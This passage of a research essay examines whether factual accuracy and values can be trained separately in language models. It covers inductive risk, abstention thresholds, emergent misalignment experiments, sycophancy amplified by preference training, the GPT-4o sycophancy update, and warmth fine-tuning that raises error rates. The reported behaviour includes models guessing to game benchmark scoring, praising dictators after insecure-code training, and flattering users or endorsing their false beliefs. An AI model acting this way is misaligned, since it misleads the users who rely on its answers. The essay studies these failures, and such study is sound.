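Stating even a plain figure involves a value judgment when the speaker is unsure of it. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner (1953) started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. He argued that since no hypothesis is completely verified, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because we think a death is far worse than a broken buckle.

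A simple calculation gives the threshold. Let a true assertion bring a benefit $b$, let a false one carry a cost $c$, and let silence count as zero. A speaker who gives a claim probability $p$ expects $pb - (1-p)c$ from asserting it, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a speaker is 80 per cent sure what the minimum wage is, and $b = 1$. If the loss from a mistake is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the speaker gives the figure. If the loss is 9, perhaps because an employer will use the figure to set its payroll, the threshold is 0.9 and the speaker says nothing, even though the evidence and the degree of belief are the same.

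A change in values can therefore change factual accuracy without changing any belief. Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 100 claims and 0.95 to another 100. If the penalty for a false assertion is 1, the model asserts all 200 claims and about 175 are true, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. If the penalty is 9, it asserts only the second 100. Accuracy rises to 95 per cent, but users receive about 80 fewer true answers.

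Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, stresses that values play only an indirect role here. Wanting a drug to be safe is not evidence that it is, and values affect only how much evidence is enough. Douglas also finds the same kind of decision at earlier stages of research. Toxicologists who test whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals must choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and the right balance depends on the harm each kind of error would do. The reports an assistant retrieves already contain many such choices, so a model can inherit value judgments from a document even when none are stated.

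Training can also set the penalty for error, $c$, without anyone choosing it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This amounts to setting $c = 0$, so the threshold for answering falls to zero and a model that optimises its score should always guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

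Silence also harms a user who needs an answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets $b = 1$ and adds a penalty $r$ for declining a question that the model could have answered, which lowers the threshold to $(c - r)/(1 + c)$. With the paper's value of $r = 2$ and an error penalty of $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.7, so the speaker who stayed silent at 80 per cent would now answer.

They tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which lacked the information needed for an answer or rested on a false premise. Other language models had estimated how serious an error would be on each question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions, against 62 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined to answer 92 per cent of the unanswerable ones, against 62 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it avoided more of the serious mistakes. Gemini's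 overall utility score was higher, at 0.82 to 0.73. That ranking depends heavily on the large share of unanswerable questions, but it shows that a model that knows more can still be worse at judging when to answer.

The best-known reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The batch is equally likely to be safe for both, but a mistake would be worse with the child, so a scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch cannot serve both users. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user judge how bad a mistake would be. In the same way, an assistant could say that it is 80 per cent sure the wage is 15 dollars and let the employer decide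 whether to check. LawZero's design, with its separate Predictor and Scaffold, applies much the same idea.

Rudner had anticipated this argument, and held that reporting a probability of 0.8 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.8, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the view does not much resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, and that the people who are supposed to weigh the risks scientists take in handling their data never learn of those risks.

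Jeffrey's proposal suits a system that answers one well-defined question with one number. It suits a chat assistant less well, because a reply of several paragraphs contains dozens of unqualified statements and the model has to choose what to leave out. The proposal also requires that preference training not change the reported probabilities.

### One network for facts and values

The first three arguments would apply to a human adviser as much as to a machine, but the fourth argument depends on how developers build language models. The same weights produce both the wage figure and the discussion of whether to raise the wage, so a training step that improves conduct can also change accuracy, as the earlier gradient formula showed.

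During pretraining, a model learns that how someone writes about one subject is evidence of how they write about others. Narrow training may therefore shift the whole character the model presents, including what it reports and what it approves of.

The main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, summarised in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It did so in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Training on false medical advice can have a similar effect.

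Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for the spread. On the "inference" account, the model treats the bad code as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then writes as that revised author in everything it does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which pretraining teaches the model many characters, later training brings out the helpful Assistant, and insecure code makes malicious characters more likely again. On the "accumulation" account, some of the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too.

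To test these accounts, Nadaf ran identical replies through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were the same, any difference in the network's internal activity reflected the supposed speaker. The differences lay in overlapping directions across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed those directions from the model's activity throughout harmful training, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing an equally large random set of directions changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the model without any harmful training raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

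The structure existed before the harmful training began, which fits the inference account. Other results fit it less well. When Nadaf trained the same model on insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With the educational version of the code, the figure was between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent, so the innocent framing that had worked in Betley's experiments did not protect the model here.

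Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar puzzle in four open-weight models. Amplifying single features of the models' activity, such as those related to deception and manipulation, produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The web documents that best matched these features were full of villains and domination. Yet training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, whereas training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did, so something besides the character in the text evidently matters. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the character account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, so a model might take on a villain's opinions but keep its factual knowledge, such as what the minimum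 wage is.

Defenders of the division can reply that training accuracy and values in the same weights need not make one affect the other. A large network has room for many directions that barely interfere with one another, and in Nadaf's experiment the harm depended on a small number of them. These studies also used deliberately harmful data and measured how one kind of bad conduct leads to another, so they don't show whether ordinary preference training changes what a model says about wages.

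### Separation by design

Each of these replies preserves part of the division, but only if developers do extra work. They would have to ask raters about facts and conduct separately, keep the factual record apart from the judgment based on it, decide openly how heavily to penalize errors, and check what else each round of training has changed. This leads to an intermediate view that the two mechanisms interact by default, but developers can measure and reduce the interaction.

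The penalty for error is one example. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A $\lambda$ of 9 corresponds to the 0.9 threshold above. Models trained with different penalties differed in how cautious they were, so a developer can choose the penalty explicitly. Stating the penalty in the prompt had almost no effect on leading models. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any of them.

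Separation usually has a price, which the gradients make visible. Suppose that improving conduct, $V$, would lower accuracy, $A$. A developer can remove the part of the training step that affects accuracy and use the direction

$$g = \nabla V - \frac{\nabla V\cdot\nabla A}{\|\nabla A\|^2}\,\nabla A.$$

Since $g$ is at right angles to $\nabla A$, accuracy stays the same to a first approximation. The gain in conduct is multiplied by $\sin^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Three quarters of the gain remains at 120 degrees, a quarter at 150 degrees, and none at 180 degrees. The last case would occur if the only way to please raters were to tell them something false, and then no engineering could both please them and preserve accuracy.

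The calculation holds only for small steps, and results in practice can be worse. Nadaf's successful intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. When Nadaf instead removed the same directions from the weight updates, the rate of misaligned answers hardly changed, at 26.6 per cent against 26.7. A developer who reports a smaller cross-effect therefore also needs to report how much of the intended effect survived.

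### Predictions for the cross-effects

If the division already works, both cross-effects should be close to zero in ordinary systems. If the critics are right that facts and values cannot be divided, the cross-effects should be substantial and persist even when developers use better labels and cleaner documents. If the intermediate view is right, they should appear under ordinary training but shrink when developers address their causes, and most of the intended effect should remain.

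The four arguments also imply different patterns of change.

| Source of the interaction | Preference training and facts | Retrieval and values |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed labels | False claims increase where raters share a misconception, and decrease once raters see the evidence | No effect from the passages themselves |
| Words such as "cruel" | Loaded descriptions change, but plain figures do not | Loaded wording in a passage changes the model's verdict |
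| Cost of error | The model asserts more or less, but gives the same probabilities when asked | Passages about serious harm make the model decline more often |
| Shared weights | Answers change on subjects that the training data never mentioned | A passage suggests a character, which the model imitates while the passage is in its input |

An experimenter could not distinguish these patterns with a single accuracy score, but might with a few variations on one question. Suppose a model stops stating the minimum wage after preference training. The experimenter can then require it to name a figure. If it still answers 15 dollars, with the same confidence as before, the training has made it more cautious. If it now answers 14, caution cannot explain the change, and the next step is to check whether the raters also believed the wage was 14 dollars.

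## How preference training rewards agreement with false beliefs

Suppose a user writes, "I think the minimum wage is 14 dollars, but I'm really not sure," when the wage is 15. The assistant can confirm the figure or correct it. If raters tend to favour replies that agree with the user, preference training will make the assistant more sycophantic, and so more likely to confirm false figures like this one.

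### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. More recent models still have the problem. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that when users stated incorrect beliefs, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao all gave some wrong answers that matched those beliefs.

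To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

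A further experiment set the two features against each other. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the reward model that had helped train Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply that endorsed the misconception and two corrections, one bare and one that explained the mistake. The sycophantic reply outscored the bare correction 95 per cent of the time, partly because a bare correction is unhelpful. The explained correction usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also preferred the explained corrections on the whole, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

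The sycophantic replies were unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. They show what a model might learn to write under strong optimization more than what raters typically see. When the researchers used the same reward model to select from 4,096 replies by a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75 per cent of the selected replies to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. Selection by a perfect judge of truth would have cut this to about 25 per cent, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

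Even so, optimizing against this reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 ordinary replies, the chosen replies were less likely to endorse users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work they liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage began. A reward model that sometimes favours agreement can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, and predicting which will happen requires a more exact account.

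### When optimization increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy, in which training multiplies the base policy's probability of each reply by $e^{kr}/Z$. Here $k = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the base policy's replies.

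Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $A = 1$ if a reply endorses the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it. Under the base policy, the probability of agreement is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$. Under the trained policy, it is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{kr}]/Z$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_k(A=1) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{kr}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{kr}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{kr}\big)}{Z}.$$

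Since $Z$ is positive, the change in sycophancy has the same sign as the covariance. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreement and high reward tend to occur together among the base policy's replies.

Because each reply either agrees or corrects, the covariance has a simple form. Let $p$ be the share of base-policy replies that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{kr}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. Then

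$$\Pr\nolimits_k(A=1) - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose the base policy confirms the 14-dollar figure 30 per cent of the time. Every agreeing reply earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0.5, and $k = 2$. Then $m_1 = e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $m_0 = e^{1} \approx 2.72$, so the share of agreeing replies after training is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54.$$

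The model now agrees with most users who make this mistake, whereas before it corrected most of them. If the base policy had agreed only 1 per cent of the time, the same rewards would have raised the share to 2.7 per cent. The difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always gives the same answer. Preference training therefore does the most damage on questions where the model's answers were already mixed.

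Swapping the two rewards reverses the effect. If corrections earn 1 and agreement earns 0.5, the same optimization lowers agreement from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent. Preference training then reduces sycophancy, and stronger optimization reduces it further.

When optimization is weak, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and agreement changes by approximately $k\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. The reward tilt, $\Delta$, is the average reward for agreeing with the false belief minus the average reward for correcting it. In the first example, the tilt is 0.5, and the approximation gives a rise of 21 points, compared with 24 from the exact formula.

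Average rewards can be a poor guide to the effect of strong optimization, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards. Suppose agreement always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, earns 3. Agreement then earns 0.7 more on average. With $k = 0.5$, agreement rises from 30 to 34 per cent. With $k = 2$, it falls to 7 per cent, because training makes the exceptionally clear corrections much more common. A few very persuasive endorsements of the false belief would have the opposite effect.

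### From raters' choices to the reward

In this account optimization only amplifies a tilt, so the tilt must come from the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a rater picks one reply over the other. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, averaging over all pairs of an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$ gives

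$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\!\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

In the example, the lead of 0.5 means that raters choose agreement about 62 per cent of the time. This modest bias was enough to raise the model's rate of agreement from 30 to 54 per cent.

The reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often, because it depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each win 60 per cent of their comparisons with corrections, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 per cent. Raters then choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward tilts slightly towards correction. The reward may also fail to follow the raters' bias if no single score fits their choices, though Shapira and colleagues prove that it does follow when the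 bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater who knows the wage is 15 dollars may still like a reply that supports the user, and a rater who believes it is 14 will favour a reply that gives that figure. If the second reason is right, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because the judge then shares the misconception.

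More recent work on preference data finds a small, uneven lean toward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the replies in three datasets on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. They calculated a margin for each dataset by taking the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracting the percentage in which it was less agreeable. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The table gives the overall margin and the margins for two kinds of claim.

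| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is thus a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The figure for invalid claims is large in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own prompts, as the shared-misconceptions explanation predicts. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including who the raters were and what they judged. Community Alignment, for example, recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values.

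Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, rewarding agreement with them can teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The model may then agree with a user who is wrong about the wage, even though every rater chose sensibly.

Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not automatically reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against judges whose grading criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had chosen them because they seemed likely to cause problems, and values drawn at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

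### The tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 replies, with instructions to support the user's view in half of them and correct it in the other half, and compared the average scores of the two groups. The supportive replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This was slightly more common after "Are you sure?" than after a tentative guess, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

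The two groups of replies were written under different instructions, so they may also have differed in warmth or confidence, and some of the measured preference may be for that style rather than for agreement. Not all of the prompts are clear tests of fact, either. In one example printed in the paper, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user guesses blue.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts how optimization changes agreement. They used best-of-$N$ sampling, WebGPT's method of generating $N$ replies and selecting the one a reward model scores highest. A reply is selected only if the other $N-1$ score lower. If $U$ is the proportion of base-policy replies that score no higher than a given reply, selection multiplies that reply's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, and agreement changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A, U^{N-1})$. A larger $N$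 concentrates selection on the highest scores, much as a larger $k$ does.

As $N$ grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt, which were the majority. Some connection was to be expected, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the sorting relied on replies that another model had been instructed to write, so the result shows that the tilt carries over to replies a model writes without such instructions.

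After reinforcement learning, the same model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, even though the reward favoured correction on most of them. The overall effect also depends on how strongly the reward favoured correction or agreement on each prompt, and on how often the model already agreed before reinforcement learning.

The theory idealises both stages of training by assuming that the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can fit any pattern in them, and that training reaches the exact optimum. It also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for agreement spreading from one subject to another through shared weights. The formulas give the condition under which training amplifies sycophancy and a penalty on agreement that would prevent it, but they do not show how much sycophancy commercial training has caused.

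### Models before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of preference training more directly, by comparing the same models before and after it. The study used three tests on three open model families with a published version from each stage of training. In the factual test, the model answered questions in mathematics and medicine and then faced increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score was how often it gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The second test measured agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology, and the third measured how far the model protected users' self-image when they asked for advice. The table shows the scores, in per cent, just before and after preference training.

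| Model | Factual | Opinion | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, fell in four and stayed the same in one. On the factual test, which matters most for whether accuracy and values can be trained separately, it fell in two of the three models. Most of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The largest increase on the opinion test after fine-tuning was 11.7 points in Olmo 3, and it came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which follows preference training.

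These results contradict the common view that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, but they are compatible with the amplification theory, which allows sycophancy to rise or fall. They also suggest that the net tilt in these pipelines was small. About half of the factual replies were already sycophantic, so $p(1-p)$ was near its maximum and a consistent tilt would have had a large effect. Olmo 3's rise from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent multiplies the odds of sycophancy by only 1.15, compared with 2.7 in the worked example. Opposite changes on individual questions may also have cancelled out.

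Yang and colleagues also found some evidence that the preference data favored sycophancy. In each model, they identified a direction in the network's internal activity that made the model more sycophantic when amplified, and the chosen replies activated it more than the rejected ones in all three families. The fine-tuning data, which was 7 to 43 times as large, activated it about as strongly on average. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, so human preferences may have had an indirect influence that the comparison cannot detect. The largest of the three models has 8 billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently.

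### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

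OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy down.

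The amplification theory makes sense of this. When developers add rewards together, the tilts add as well, in proportion to their weights:

$$\Delta = w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2.$$

Suppose the primary signal has a tilt of −0.5 and user feedback has a tilt of +1. If all the weight is on the primary signal, training reduces sycophancy. Moving 40 per cent of the weight to user feedback gives a combined tilt of $0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.1$, so training increases sycophancy. These numbers are invented, but they show how a useful signal with less than half the weight can reverse training's effect on sycophancy.

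OpenAI released the new model after its standard evaluations looked good and a small number of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were unlikely to reveal the fault, because it came from training the model on what people like.

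The case provides limited evidence about factual accuracy. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and described emotional validation more than false statements. It did not report how often the updated model endorsed factual errors.

### Does a correct document protect the answer?

A defender of the division can reply that the assistant should retrieve the labour department's page, which shows that the user is wrong, rather than rely on its weights for the wage. In the worked example, if the page reduced the base policy's agreement from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the same reward tilt would raise it to only 2.7 per cent. Raters who could see the page might also stop favouring agreement, which would remove the tilt.

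All of this depends on the model following the document when the user contradicts it, but few experiments test this by putting a user's mistaken claim and a correct document in the same prompt. The closest ones test only finished models, not the same models before preference training, so they show whether documents reduce sycophancy but not how much of it preference training caused.

The most direct test is in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, official reviews in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as low, medium, high or very high. They asked 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to choose the correct rating. In some prompts the user insisted on a wrong rating, and the researchers varied how much of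 the assessment's text the prompt included.

Mistral-7B chose the correct rating from four options 52.9 per cent of the time when it saw only the claim and the user expressed no view. When the user said that leading climate scientists disagreed with the correct rating, accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent. Adding the assessment's summary of the evidence raised it to 38.1 per cent, and also adding its discussion of research gaps and its explanation of the experts' confidence raised it to 58.6 per cent. Under the same pressure, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5 to 7.4 per cent and recovered only to 26.6 per cent with the evidence summary, which is about chance.

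Documents therefore helped these models a good deal but did not make them reliable. In the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families, adding the discussion of research gaps was associated with greater susceptibility to the user, perhaps because the stated uncertainty gave the models a reason to agree with the user. The task is harder than reading a wage off a page, since a summary of evidence does not specify a confidence rating. The models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones.

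Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish between giving in to the user and ignoring the document, two failures that look alike in a test of this kind. They wrote pairs of documents that supported opposite answers to the same question and kept only the pairs that led to clearly opposed replies when no user applied pressure. Those replies had an average contradiction score of 0.957 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a supposed authority then asserted one of the answers, the score fell to between 0.29 and 0.45 across seven open models on questions in mathematics and physics. Increasing the pressure further changed the replies little. Under pressure, the documents had much less influence on the answer, even where the model did not openly reverse itself. The experiment measures whether a model follows its document, regardless of whether the document is right.

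Results from larger models are more encouraging for the defender. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. When the user suggested one wrong answer and an apparently reliable source gave another, models that changed their answer adopted the source's more often than the user's. Lookup tool results were among the most persuasive sources. The experiment suggests that these models would give the labour department's page more weight than the user's guess, but because both suggestions were wrong, it did not measure how often a correct document leads a model to the right answer.

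They also found that models deferred to the user's false belief about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This complicates the idea that sycophancy is an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that much factual sycophancy is a misapplication of a useful ability, revising an answer in light of new information. The model treats the user's remark as evidence and gives it too much weight.

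If so, reducing sycophancy may also weaken retrieval. In a test where half the user's suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted them 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions that warned a model against deferring to users made it defer less to reliable sources too. Training an assistant to defer less to users could therefore make it less likely to accept the current wage from a government page.

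Some retrieved text makes sycophancy worse. Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a long analytical text on other topics lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes increased GPT-4o's sycophancy, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

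A user's false belief can also keep a chatbot from finding the document that would correct it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots with questions about the news that contained a false premise. The chatbots often accepted the premise and searched for material consistent with it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at detecting the falsehoods, accepted 20 per cent of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64 per cent. Both models now have successors, but the problem applies to any system that writes its own search queries. If a user asks why the state cut its minimum wage to 14 dollars, an assistant that searches for the reasons may collect articles about business lobbying and never open the page that lists the wage as 15 dollars.

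## What training for warmth or persuasion does to accuracy

Raters who favour answers that agree with the user sometimes reward false claims, because some users are wrong. Developers also train models for qualities with no obvious connection to facts, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. If accuracy and values can be trained by separate mechanisms, a developer should be able to make an assistant friendlier without changing its answer to a question about the minimum wage, as long as the training data contains no errors.

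### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth training on Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, sampled evenly across six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice and coding. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

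This was supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment concerns training for manner in general and bears only indirectly on preference optimization.

The original and warm models then answered questions from four tests in their own words. Warm models made more errors on all four.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
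| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

In a regression that controlled for model and test, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points after training. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tests, and the average relative increase was 60 per cent.

The researchers also added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the question. The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Warm models also made more mistakes when the user had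 stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for only some of the loss.

### An average of 7 points and a headline of 10 to 30

The abstract of the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points after warmth training. That is well above the average rise of 7.43 points, which covers only questions with nothing added and pools five models that behaved very differently. An appendix breaks the results down, and the table gives the rise in error rate, in percentage points, for four of the 18 kinds of prompt.

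| Model | Question alone | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The rise in errors exceeded 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and prompt, nearly all of them with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The rise never reached 10 points with GPT-4o. The headline range describes the worse cases, and its top figure comes from one model with users who were both sad and mistaken. Sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so a developer could not assume that a user's sadness would make a new model less accurate.

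### Ruling out other causes

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in ways unrelated to warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The training had therefore not caused a general loss of ability or safeguards, and a developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the loss of accuracy.

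Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

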